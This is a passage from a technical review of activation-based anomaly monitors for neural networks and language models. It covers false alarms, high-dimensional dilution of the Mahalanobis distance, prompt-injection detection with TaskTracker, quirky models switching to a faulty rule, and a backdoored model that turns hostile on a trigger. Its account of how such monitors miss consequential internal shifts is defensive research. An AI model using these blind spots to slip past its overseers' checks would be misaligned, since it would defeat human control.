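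| Alice, a much harder sum, answered by the normal rule | false alarm | false alarm | correct |

Experimenters usually check whether an output is correct, because they have the labels to do so, and seldom check whether it changed. A wrong output does not show that a disturbance changed it, since the model may have given the same wrong answer before.

### Alarms on correct predictions

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor in a safety-critical system exists to stop wrong predictions, and that researchers should evaluate it on how well it does this. They call an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong. They consider novelty only a vague stand-in for error, because nobody can say how far a photograph must depart from the training data before it counts as new. One of their classifiers labels 93.7% of CIFAR-10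 test images correctly. It still labels 80.4% correctly when they brighten the images by a factor of 2, then 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at a factor of 4.

Suppose a monitor detects brightening perfectly, and we show it 100 original images and 100 images brightened by a factor of 3. It raises 100 alarms, all on brightened images, but the classifier labels about 55 of those images correctly. It raises no alarm on the six or so originals that the classifier gets wrong. Although the monitor is flawless at detecting novelty, its precision at detecting errors is 0.45 (the share of alarms that are on errors) and its recall is 0.88 (the share of errors that get an alarm).

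Guérin and colleagues ran this thought experiment in 54 scenarios that combined 27 datasets with two network designs. They simulated a perfect novelty detector by using their knowledge of which dataset each image came from. A third of the scenarios used images of classes the network had never learned, a third used brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and a third used adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a classifier fail.

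With unknown classes, precision was always 1, because the classifier had no correct label to give. But the median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these scenarios the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on familiar kinds of image. With altered and attacked images, recall was lower still, and precision also fell because the classifier got many of those images right.

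Their results for a real monitor, Outside-the-Box, are more useful here. This older relative of the box monitors from 2026 fits the smallest box that contains the training activations and rejects anything outside it. Averaged over the 54 scenarios, its precision at detecting errors was 0.68 and its recall was 0.75, so about a third of its alarms were on correct predictions. The share of false alarms was presumably higher on images that were merely altered, because the average includes the scenarios with unknown classes, where an alarm on a new image cannot be false by this standard.

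To test whether errors in the trusted set caused the false alarms, Guérin and colleagues refitted the boxes without the training images that the classifier had got wrong (127 of 50,000 for one of the networks). The monitor caught slightly more errors (recall rose to 0.77), but the same share of its alarms were false (precision stayed at 0.68).

The choice of standard also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in pairs, and the results for detecting novelty did not match those for detecting errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, adopts their standard. It counts a monitor as good if it rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

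This standard seems right for a classifier in a car or a drone, but it would be wrong for mechanistic anomaly detection because it counts every alarm on a correct answer as false, including the alarm on Bob's 23 + 45 = 70.

### New names and harder questions

The evidence for language models is less direct because the quirky-model experiments report AUROCs rather than alarm rates. However, they include new names and harder questions, two changes that a good monitor should ignore.

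Replacing one Alice-like name with another doesn't change the model's rule, so it shouldn't change the answer, but it may still produce a large Mahalanobis distance. If every trusted prompt contains the word "Alice", trusted activations hardly vary along whatever directions encode the name, so any other name can look extremely unusual.

The name results fit this account. Johnston and colleagues ran the same detector, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, with the original pair of names and with the larger set. Detection with the larger set was no better on any dataset except modular addition, and in many cases it was much worse. They say this supports their suspicion that earlier detectors had relied on the name.

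EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, found the same problem in a detector built on probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. The group trained the probes to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions. Detection got significantly worse when the name of the person in the prompt varied, even though a good probe should not depend on that name.

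The decline may also have a second cause: the normal test cases contain names that are absent from the trusted set, and those names may raise their scores. The AUROC does not separate this effect from the loss of an easy cue. Either is a problem for an operator. A monitor that relies on the absence of "Alice" will also raise an alarm for Carol, even if the model answers Carol's questions well.

The effect of difficulty is easiest to see in the population dataset, which asks whether a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's layer 16 activations along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. The first component separated anomalous questions from normal ones, and the second separated the trusted questions from the normal test questions. EleutherAI suggests that the second component may track difficulty, which in this dataset depends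 on the size of the population.

Johnston and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.909 across their detectors for Mistral on this dataset. The shift along the second component could still cause the problem Mallen and Belrose warned of, in which a threshold set on easy questions raises alarms on hard ones that the model answers normally. The plot makes this likely but does not show how often it would happen. Difficulty does not always cause such a shift, since EleutherAI saw no separation at layer 16 between trusted and test questions on the sentiment dataset.

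The most extreme harmless shift was in SciQ, a science dataset, where the correct answer flipped almost entirely from "true" to "false". The mean AUROC across detectors was 0.524 for Mistral and 0.415 for Llama.

An AUROC of 0.415 means that an anomalous question outscores a normal one only 41.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.585, but an operator without labelled anomalies could not know to reverse them.

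The flipped labels may explain this. Trusted activations on SciQ come almost entirely from questions where the right answer is "true". On the hard questions, the normal rule nearly always leads to "false", while Bob's faulty rule may sometimes lead to "true". Some anomalous cases could therefore be closer to the trusted set than the normal ones are. For Mistral, the plain Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.464 across layers, which is consistent with this explanation but far from proving it.

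Llama's lower figure is weaker evidence because Johnston and colleagues found that Llama never learned the quirky behaviour on SciQ. It did not switch to a faulty rule there, so the detectors could only pick up the names.

The label flip cannot be the full explanation either. The labels flipped just as completely in the population dataset, where "true" was correct for all of the easy normal questions and none of the hard ones. Mistral's mean AUROC on that dataset was 0.909, as reported above, but Llama's was 0.494, even though Llama had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently there. Whether a detector still works under a harmless shift seems to depend on the model and the task in ways that nobody can yet predict.

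### Instructions that the model ignores

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in text the model is only supposed to read, such as a web page it has to summarise. The model does not always obey. When it ignores the instruction, the input has changed with no visible effect on the output, and we can ask whether the activations change anyway.

*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) presents TaskTracker, a detector for such attacks. It records the activation at the last token after the user's request alone, and again after the request together with the outside text. A small trained network converts each activation into a shorter vector, and TaskTracker treats a large distance between the two vectors as a sign of an injection.

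Unlike the monitors discussed so far, TaskTracker compares the model's activations with those from a moment earlier in the same conversation, not with a separate trusted set. Its distance measure was also trained on about 418,000 clean examples and as many with injected instructions, so its results may not carry over to a monitor built only from normal data.

Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the models' answers by whether the model had carried out the injected instruction, refused it, or not reacted to it. The average distances were similar across the three groups. On this evidence, the detector responds even to instructions that the model ignores.

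Only the no-reaction group is relevant here, because a refusal changes the output. It is slightly uncertain which cases belong in that group. Abdelnabi and colleagues generated each answer only once, and they note that an instruction the model ignored that time might have succeeded another time. They also recorded the activations with an extra prompt asking the model to list its tasks, but generated the answers without it.

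Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise 1,000 conversations between ChatGPT and its users, which are full of requests that the model should treat as material to summarise. When the prompt said only that a conversation followed, the average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for ordinary clean text and 1.57 for injected instructions. A prompt that marked off the conversation and told the model not to follow instructions in it lowered the distance to 1.03. A much more forceful version, partly in capitals, lowered it to 0.54, which is no higher than for clean text.

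Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the detector responds to instructions the model is likely to act on. If so, it should respond less to those the model ignores, which does not fit easily with the comparable distances in the three groups. Both results could be explained if the distance depends on whether the model registers text as an instruction addressed to it, which a firm warning can prevent, and much less on whether the model then complies. This is a guess, because Abdelnabi and colleagues do not report whether the summarising model followed any of the requests.

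The layer also matters for harmless wording. Abdelnabi and colleagues compared direct instructions to answer a question with clean text that worked the same question into a sentence, with wording like "you may be wondering". They used a simpler version of the detector, a linear classifier on the change in activations, with the small model Phi-3 3.8B. The AUROC was 0.577 at layer 7, where the classifier could barely separate the two, and 0.997 at layer 23.

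Abdelnabi and colleagues would not count alarms on ignored instructions as false, because they regard any instruction that gets in through the data as a security problem, whether or not it is harmful. An operator who wants alerts only about hijacked answers would count them as false.

### What a direct test would look like

None of these experiments moves a model's activations while holding its output fixed and then counts a monitor's alarms. We hardly need such an experiment for the last layer of a classifier, because we can calculate how far the activations must move in the null space to trigger an alarm. But that calculation does not show how often harmless changes in real inputs move them that far in the null space.

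Rewritten questions could be used to test for false alarms on a language model. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues described earlier, Qwen3-32B still answered 2,201 of the 2,394 rewrites correctly. One could fit a monitor to the activations on ordinary questions, set its threshold to flag 5% of them, and count how many of these 2,201 rewrites it flags. A rate well above 5% would be direct evidence of false alarms. A stricter test would use only rewrites that barely change the probability of any answer option, since a model can pick the same option with much less confidence.

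### Checking an alarm before acting on it

False alarms do less harm if something else checks them before anyone acts on them. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a two-stage monitor for robots that works this way. A small language model turns a description of the scene into a vector, and the monitor compares it with vectors from the robot's past experience. If the new vector is too far from its closest matches, a larger language model assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous and whether the robot should respond.

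The distances here come from a separate language model, not from the network that flies the drone. They measure how unfamiliar the scene is, so the first stage detects novelty and the second stage determines whether that novelty matters.

In a test, a real drone had to land on a red box among scattered objects. The first stage raised an alarm over a keyboard on the ground, which was new to the drone. The second stage correctly classified the keyboard as no reason to abandon the landing.

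Sinha and colleagues measured the second stage separately, on text descriptions of anomalies that an air taxi might meet. Some were harmless, such as a plane on a known flight path, and others were dangerous, such as a fighter jet. "With reasoning" means that the model assessed each object in the scene before giving its verdict:

| Model used for the second check | Dangerous anomalies it acted on | Harmless anomalies it acted on |
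|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with reasoning | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, with reasoning | 89% | 10% |

With reasoning, GPT-4 dismissed 90% of the harmless anomalies. An earlier example had about 500 false alarms for each real anomaly, and at this rate a second check would reduce them to about 50. It would also dismiss 11% of the real anomalies that the first stage caught. These models are old, and a current one might do better, but any check that can dismiss false alarms can also dismiss true ones. A second check also can't catch anomalies that the first stage misses, because it only runs after an alarm.

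The check also takes time. The small embedding model took an average of 0.028 seconds on the drone's computer, while a query to GPT-4 with reasoning took 18.88 seconds. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second, the average speed in one of the simulated flights, covers about 47 metres during the GPT-4 query. Sinha and colleagues handle the delay by having the drone plan several escape routes and keep them all open while it waits, which generally means slowing down.

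In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the refuge the language model chose every time, compared with 23% for a planner that ignored the delay. But the simulation allowed only 1.5 seconds for the model's answer. The test with the real drone used GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning, which took about 3 seconds and is much less accurate than GPT-4.

How often the robot runs the slow check unnecessarily depends on how much harmless variety the trusted set covers. In a driving simulator, Sinha and colleagues also tried a first stage that worked directly on camera images, using vectors from an image model called CLIP. It flagged 5% of normal scenes when the trusted set included the routes used in the test. When they removed every route on which an anomaly ever appeared, it flagged 57%, a rate that would send more than half of ordinary scenes on a new route to the slow check. They attribute the increase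 to small visual differences, irrelevant to safety, on the unfamiliar routes.

They propose that the monitor could learn from the second check, so that the same harmless keyboard does not trigger it twice. This would reduce repeat false alarms, but any dangerous anomaly that the check wrongly cleared would also join the trusted set and become harder to catch.

For mechanistic anomaly detection, the second check would need different evidence. The language model in these experiments can judge whether a scene is dangerous from a description of it. If we showed it Bob's question and the answer "false", it would dismiss a true alarm because the answer to the simple sum is correct.

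## Do they miss small changes with large consequences?

Activation-distance monitors can miss changes that reverse a model's answer, partly because an extreme shift along one of a model's thousands of directions barely changes the total distance. The experimental evidence is more limited. Detectors did little better than chance on two tasks where a quirky version of Llama 3.1 8B had learned to switch rules, but one of those tasks has a flaw that could explain the failure.

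### How other directions hide a shift

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the model's logit for "yes" was $4a_1-2$. A shift of 5 standard deviations along $a_1$ raises the logit from −2 to 18 and the probability of "yes" from 0.12 to almost 1. With only two directions, a monitor with a threshold of 3 easily detects this shift.

Now give the model 4,096 independent Gaussian directions, which is the width of the residual stream in both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and let the output still depend only on $a_1$. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

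$$d_M^2=\sum_{i=1}^{4096}u_i^2$$

where $u_i$ is the number of standard deviations between the activation and the trusted mean along direction $i$. On trusted inputs, each term has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8192}$, or about 90.5. A threshold that flags 5% of trusted inputs is about 4,246.

The shift of 5 standard deviations adds 25 to the squared distance on average, just over a quarter of the standard deviation caused by chance variation in the other directions. The monitor therefore flags only 8–9% of shifted activations, compared with 5% of unshifted ones. A test on $a_1$ alone, with the same false alarm rate, would catch the shift over 99% of the time.

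This effect, which also appeared in the earlier example with 2,048 coordinates, is called dilution. It gets worse as the number of directions grows:

| Number of directions | Threshold for the squared distance | Chance of catching a shift of 5 standard deviations | Shift needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | over 99% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 124 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,075 | 14% | 8.7 |
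| 4,096 | 4,246 | 9% | 12.3 |

The gap between the mean and the threshold grows with the square root of the number of directions, while a shift adds the square of its size to the squared distance. The shift needed for an even chance of detection therefore grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of directions, so 16 times as many directions require a shift about twice as large. At 4,096 directions, a shift must be about 18 standard deviations to be caught 95% of the time.

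Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen (2016), in *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control*, proved a general version of this. If outliers differ from normal data only within a few dimensions, their average excess in squared distance stays fixed as the number of dimensions grows, but the random variation in that distance keeps growing. Their result implies that the probability of an outlier having a larger distance than a normal point falls to one half, which is an AUROC of 0.5, although they describe it as falling towards zero.

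Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) ran a simulation in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* with 1,024 independent dimensions, placing the anomalies 8 standard deviations from the nearest normal class along one of them. That dimension alone separates the anomalies from the normal data almost perfectly, but the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.83, as the calculation above predicts.

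A similar pattern appeared in a real image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and used to detect images from CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images were clearly further away than normal images along the 120 directions where the training data varied most, but about as far away along the rest. The many uninformative directions lowered the AUROC to 0.75.

### Looking at fewer directions

If we know which direction matters, we can avoid dilution by testing that direction alone. If we don't, we can check every direction separately and raise an alarm when any is extreme. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% across 4,096 independent directions, each needs a threshold of about 4.4 standard deviations. This monitor would catch our shift of 5 standard deviations about three times in four, compared with less than one time in ten for the distance monitor.

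But this only works if the shift lies along one of the directions we check. If the same shift is spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, it moves each by less than 0.1 standard deviations, and the check is almost useless. *An adaptable generalization of Hotelling's $T^2$ test in high dimension* (2016) makes the same comparison for tests of whether a group's average has moved. Tests on the largest single coordinate beat a distance-based test when the shift affects very few coordinates, but lose power when it affects many.

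Counting extreme coordinates is even worse at detecting small changes with large consequences. If RangeAD raises an alarm only when 10% of neurons are out of range, a shift in one neuron will never trigger the alarm, however large the shift is.

Ren and colleagues tried to cancel the uninformative directions instead. Their relative Mahalanobis distance starts with the squared distance to the nearest class, $d_k^2$, and subtracts the squared distance $d_0^2$ to a single Gaussian fitted to all the classes together:

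$$d_{\mathrm{rel}}^2(h)=\min_k d_k^2(h)-d_0^2(h)$$

A direction that varies in the same way in every class adds nearly the same amount to both terms, so its contribution mostly cancels. This gave perfect detection in the simulation and raised the AUROC on the CIFAR-100 classifier from 0.75 to 0.81. On some networks that had been pre-trained on other data and then fine-tuned, the plain distance did as well or slightly better.

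The correction uses class labels to find the directions that matter, but a language model answering questions may have no comparable classes. Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified relative distance on quirky models in preliminary experiments. It performed poorly compared with the plain Mahalanobis distance, and they dropped it.

### Correlated directions

Real activations are not independent, but correlation alone does not change the table if we know the covariance exactly. The Mahalanobis distance rescales correlated coordinates into uncorrelated ones, so the sum still has 4,096 terms. Correlation only changes how many standard deviations a particular move counts for.

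Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, so they almost always rise and fall together. Raising both by 1 adds only about 1 to the squared distance. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 adds 200, which the monitor would catch about 70% of the time even with 4,096 directions. The monitor can therefore easily catch a small change that breaks a strong correlation but miss a much larger one that follows the usual pattern.

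Some builders keep only each coordinate's variance, which is simpler to estimate, but ignoring correlations makes dilution worse. If every pair of the 4,096 coordinates had a correlation of 0.1, this simplified squared distance would have a standard deviation of about 586 instead of 90.5, because many coordinates would tend to be extreme on the same inputs. The 25 units from our shift would then be even harder to notice.

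### Small trusted sets

The calculation so far assumes that the builder knows the true mean and covariance. In practice, the trusted set may be too small to estimate them well.

With $n$ trusted examples, the estimated covariance covers at most $n-1$ directions, so 1,000 examples cover at most 999 of the 4,096. If the builder drops the rest, the monitor cannot detect any shift along them, and a shift in a random direction keeps, on average, only about a quarter of its squared length. The quirky-model experiments have this problem too. Johnston and colleagues say their datasets are small compared with the activation dimension, and for one of their offline scores they first projected the activations onto the directions that the trusted data cover.

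The problem remains when there are slightly more examples than dimensions. With 5,000 Gaussian examples in 4,096 dimensions, the estimated covariance has an inverse, but it understates the variance along some directions so badly that new normal inputs have an average squared distance of about 22,700, compared with about 4,095 for the examples used for fitting. A threshold set on the fitting examples would flag practically every new input.

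The builder can fix the false alarm rate by setting the threshold on fresh normal examples, but the extra noise remains. A shift would then have to be about 19 standard deviations, instead of 12, to have an even chance of being detected. With 50,000 examples, it would have to be about 12.5. Gavish, Talmon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension* that the distance may fail completely when the measurements are noisy and the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions.

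Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much a poor covariance estimate worsens detection on a chatbot task. They fine-tuned a small language model with 768-dimensional activations on five examples of each kind of request, then tried to detect unfamiliar kinds of request. With the same model, the AUROC was 0.85 when they estimated the covariance from 60 examples and 0.99 when they used about 30,000. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, which is still too few for the covariance to have an inverse.

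They also tested a remedy called shrinkage, for builders who cannot get more data. It mixes the estimated covariance with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_{\mathrm{shrink}}=0.9\,\Sigma+0.1\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances and $I$ is the identity matrix. On the same dataset, again with five examples of each kind of request, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. It made no difference on another dataset with 1,500 examples. These experiments tested unfamiliar requests, not small changes with large effects, so they are only evidence about how well a builder can estimate the distance. The dilution shown in the table would remain even if the estimate were perfect.

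### Quirky Llama and quirky Mistral

Johnston and colleagues' experiments come closer to testing this directly, because changing one name in the prompt can reverse the model's answer. Their monitors were meant to detect when the model uses Bob's faulty rule, so a miss is a Bob-like question that scores no higher than the Alice-like ones.

The online detectors did well on both models on the five arithmetic datasets, with mean AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.97 for Llama. On the other subjects, the detectors' mean AUROC was always below 0.53 for Llama but ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 for Mistral.

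Some of Llama's low scores should not count against the monitor. On three of these datasets (science questions, the hemispheres of cities, and whether one sentence follows from another), Llama did not learn to switch between rules, so there was no anomaly to catch. EleutherAI checked this by comparing how well the model's answers for each character fitted that character's labels and the other's. On these three datasets, the answers for at least one character fitted the other character's labels better.

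That leaves population and sentiment, where Llama did learn to treat the two kinds of name differently. Its mean AUROC was 0.494 on population and 0.528 on sentiment. The best online detectors reached 0.581 and 0.741, but the 0.741 comes from one that uses estimates of how internal changes affect a probe's accuracy, a type of feature that a later section covers. Detectors that used only activations did worse on sentiment. These are their AUROCs, averaged over layers:

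| Detector on activations | Population, Llama | Population, Mistral | Sentiment, Llama | Sentiment, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.504 | 0.867 | 0.532 | 0.597 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.581 | 0.864 | 0.488 | 0.619 |
| Quantum entropy (offline) | 0.566 | 0.875 | 0.635 | 0.746 |

If a detector's scores have the same distribution for Bob-like and Alice-like questions, its AUROC is 0.5, and a threshold that flags 5% of the Alice-like questions also catches only 5% of the Bob-like ones. The two distance-based detectors were close to this on Llama.

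Quantum entropy, the offline score, gives extra weight to directions that vary more in the test data than in the trusted data. This makes it a rough check on dilution, because it can pick up a direction whose effect would be lost among thousands of others in the plain distance. On sentiment, with the layers combined, it reached an AUROC of 0.789 for Llama, compared with 0.541 for the Mahalanobis distance, so the activations contained a usable signal that the distance mostly failed to detect.

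On the population dataset, the combined offline score was 1.000 for Mistral but only 0.538 for Llama, so dilution alone is a less convincing explanation for Llama's result there. The offline score also benefited from a test set with many Bob-like questions that all followed the same rule. A monitor meant to detect a rare anomaly would not have that advantage.

### Separation predicted detection

EleutherAI looked for a measurement that would explain when detection worked. At each layer, it compared the distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like questions with the total spread of the activations:

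$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\mathrm{Alice}}-\mu_{\mathrm{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all test activations. A separation of 0.01 means the squared distance between the two averages is 1% of the total variance.

Separation predicted the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC well, and Llama had less separation than Mistral. Johnston and colleagues found no strong detectors where separation was below 0.01 and few weak ones where it was above 0.1. The science dataset was the main exception.

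Dilution would produce roughly this pattern. Suppose all 4,096 directions have the same variance and the normal test questions are centred on the trusted mean. At a separation of 0.01, the two averages are about 6.4 standard deviations apart, and the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.63. At 0.1, they are about 20 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is above 0.99. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the close match may be partly luck.

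An operator cannot measure separation in advance, because that requires labelled examples of the anomaly. Separation also explains little on its own, since a detector that measures distance from normal activations will naturally do better when the anomalous ones are further away. We still don't know why Llama's anomalous activations were closer.

EleutherAI found only a weak relationship between how far apart activations are and how far apart the outputs are. Separation on the logits, measured the same way, accounted for 9% of the variation in activation separation ($R^2=0.09$). Two related comparisons, which averaged over layers, gave an $R^2$ of 0.21 for the total variance of the logits and 0.18 for another measure of the difference between Alice and Bob.

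The correlation of 0.09 suggests that the size of the output difference is a poor predictor of the size of the internal one. But logit separation compares averages, which can hide large differences in individual answers. Suppose Alice answers "true" to 50 of 100 questions, and Bob answers "true" to the other 50 with the same confidence. They disagree on every question, but their average logits are the same, so the logit separation is zero. The weak correlation is therefore only modest evidence that large output changes can come with small internal ones.

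### Other explanations for the Llama results

Llama may have been harder to monitor because its quirky behaviour was weaker. On the non-arithmetic datasets, it was less confident than Mistral and gave more weight to the correct answer even when the prompt named a Bob-like character. Across datasets, Llama's detection scores rose with the strength of its quirky behaviour, but this relationship was weaker for Mistral. EleutherAI still describes Llama as "unambiguously quirky" and concludes that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect.

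That conclusion is based on very few cases. On population, the flipped labels described earlier could have moved Llama's activations on the Alice-like test questions away from the trusted set, hiding any difference from the Bob-like ones. Mistral's detectors, however, still worked despite the same shift.

The sentiment dataset provides the best example in these experiments of a rule change that leaves activations within their usual range. Johnston and colleagues single it out for strong quirky behaviour and poor detection, and Mistral's distance-based scores on it were low too. In EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, plots of Mistral's layer 16 activations separated "true" from "false" on this dataset but did not separate normal from anomalous questions.

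High scores can also mislead. Mistral did not properly learn the quirky behaviour on modular addition, but its mean AUROC there was 0.878. The detectors may have been responding to the names Alice and Bob. This could partly explain every AUROC in these comparisons, including the ones that pool questions on which Alice and Bob agree with questions on which they differ.

We cannot tell from two models whether detection gets harder as models improve, because Llama, the more capable one, also differs from the other in its training data. Work on image models suggests that differences of this size are common. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) found that the same Mahalanobis detector could work on one pretrained model and fail on another. It also found that large separation along many individual directions did not guarantee good detection,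 so the link between separation and AUROC in the quirky models may not hold elsewhere.

### Small changes to the input

An activation monitor doesn't measure how much of the text changed, and a small change to the input can cause a large change in the activations. On the population task, swapping one name in the prompt moved the quirky Mistral model's activations far enough for the detectors to detect the change, but it didn't move the quirky Llama model's activations far enough.

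Activation-distance monitors can also miss changes that do affect a model's output. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests a backdoored model that replies with hostility when a biography identifies the user as a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance detects this with an AUROC of only 0.554, where 0.5 is chance.

EleutherAI found that the Mahalanobis distance on activations could detect adversarial images in a standard classifier with an AUROC of around 0.8, depending on the layer. Although the changes to the images were small, they often changed the network's activations enough to be detected.

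On a classifier trained to resist these attacks, the same detector did no better than chance. It may have failed to notice small internal changes that alter the label. But EleutherAI does not report how many of the attacks succeeded, and if most left the label unchanged, a monitor meant to catch wrong answers would have missed few.

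## Can directions that hardly affect the output still help detection?

Directions that hardly affect the output can greatly help a monitor detect unfamiliar images. In one image classifier, a score that used only the part of the activation with little influence on the prediction detected far-OOD images better than the same score on the whole activation. Deleting those directions to reduce dilution would have removed the most useful ones. However, a direction that helps detect unfamiliar inputs may not help determine whether the model's answer is wrong.

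### Low-variance directions in a CIFAR-10 classifier

Early evidence came from *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020). Kamoi and Kobayashi investigated why the Mahalanobis detector for image classifiers worked well despite its implausible assumption that activations vary in the same way within every class.

Kamoi and Kobayashi took a ResNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose penultimate activation has 512 coordinates, and ranked its principal components by how much the training activations varied along them. A simple classifier that used only the first 9 components labelled 94.1% of images correctly, the same as one that used all 512. A classifier that used only components 10 to 512 got 20.5% right, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. The cut-off at 9 is a natural one, since the averages of ten classes span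 at most nine dimensions, though they call it arbitrary.

They then computed the Mahalanobis distance from subsets of the components:

$$d_S^2=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the activation's position along component $i$ relative to the mean, $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training activations along it, and $S$ is the set of components to include. The monitor was meant to catch photographs of house numbers, which are not among the classifier's ten classes:

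| Components used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 0.939 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.881 |
| 10 to 512 | 0.941 |

Dropping the nine components that were sufficient for classification did not hurt detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the activations of foreign images spread out more than those of normal images even along the low-variance components. The Mahalanobis distance divides by each component's variance, so a small excess along these components adds a lot to the score.

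The classification and detection experiments used slightly different components. For the distances in the table, Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted the nearest class mean from each activation before finding the components, but not for the classification test. However, they also tried a distance from a single mean for all classes, which matches the classification test. Its AUROC was 0.939 with or without the first nine components.

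A more important limitation is that they selected components by variance, not by effect on the output. The 20.5% accuracy shows that components 10 to 512 contain little information about the class, but moving an activation along them could still change the original network's logits.

### A detector based on the null space

Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, started from the network's weights. They considered the opposite of an adversarial attack, where a large change to the input leaves the output the same. If the change lies in a layer's null space, the network can give a confident answer to an input that looks nothing like its training data.

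Their score is the share of an activation's length that lies outside the null space:

$$r(a)=\frac{\lVert P_W a\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

where $P_W$ removes the null-space part of the activation. Suppose the part that affects the logits has length 8 and the null-space part has length 6. The whole activation then has length 10, and the score is 0.8. If the null-space part grows to 15, the score falls to 8/17, or about 0.47, while the logits stay the same. The detector treats a low score as a sign of an outlier.

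Cook and colleagues also added the score to the loss that the network minimises during training. The added term seems to have the wrong sign as written, because minimising it would lower the score on familiar images and make them look more like outliers.

They tested the method on a small network that took its input from a larger CIFAR-10 classifier. They trained the small network on five of the ten classes and treated the other five as unknown, repeating this for all 252 ways of choosing five classes. The null-space score beat several dedicated outlier detectors but did worse than nearest neighbours and the local outlier factor, both of which use the whole activation. Because the larger classifier had been trained on all ten classes, its features may have made the "unknown" classes easier to detect than classes that neither network had seen.

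This experiment shows that the null space can contain a useful signal. The competing detectors also used different scoring methods, so the experiment does not show that this signal is better than the one in the rest of the activation.

### How ActSub splits an activation

Zöngür and colleagues made that comparison with ActSub, a detector that also uses directions with a small but non-zero effect on the logits. It applies the singular value decomposition to the weights of the classifier's last layer:

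$$W=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$, written $v_1,v_2,\dots$, are perpendicular directions in activation space, in order of decreasing effect on the logits. ActSub assigns the first $k$ to the decisive part of the activation and the rest to the insignificant part:

$$a_{\mathrm{dec}}=\sum_{i\le k}(v_i^{\top}a)\,v_i,\qquad a_{\mathrm{ins}}=a-a_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Zöngür and colleagues choose $k$ so that the average lengths of the two parts on training images are as close as possible. They treat length as a rough measure of how much information each part contains. At this value of $k$, the decisive part alone gave about the best classification accuracy they could reach, so the insignificant part contributed little to the predictions.

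ActSub then computes a separate score for each part. For the insignificant part, it finds the $N$ most similar activations in a random tenth of the training set and averages their cosine similarity to the new one:

$$S_{\mathrm{ins}}=-\log\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\left(a_{\mathrm{ins}},a_{\mathrm{ins}}^{(j)}\right)\right)$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The logarithm spreads out similarities near 1. An average similarity of 0.9 gives a score of about 2.3, and 0.99 gives about 4.6. A high score means the image looks normal.

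For the decisive part, ActSub uses activation shaping, a family of methods that prune or rescale an activation's coordinates according to their size. Insignificant directions can interfere with this. Two activations can produce the same logits but have different largest coordinates, in which case shaping would treat them differently. ActSub removes the insignificant part first, shapes what remains, and computes new logits $z_j$. It scores them by

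$$S_{\mathrm{dec}}=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

which researchers call the energy score. It is high when at least one logit is high, so it mainly measures how strongly the model supports some label.

The final score is $S_{\mathrm{ins}}^{\lambda}\,S_{\mathrm{dec}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the influence of the insignificant part. Zöngür and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using a validation set. In their main ImageNet experiments, this set consisted of foreign images, so an operator with only trusted data could not tune $\lambda$ this way.

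### Which part detects unfamiliar images?

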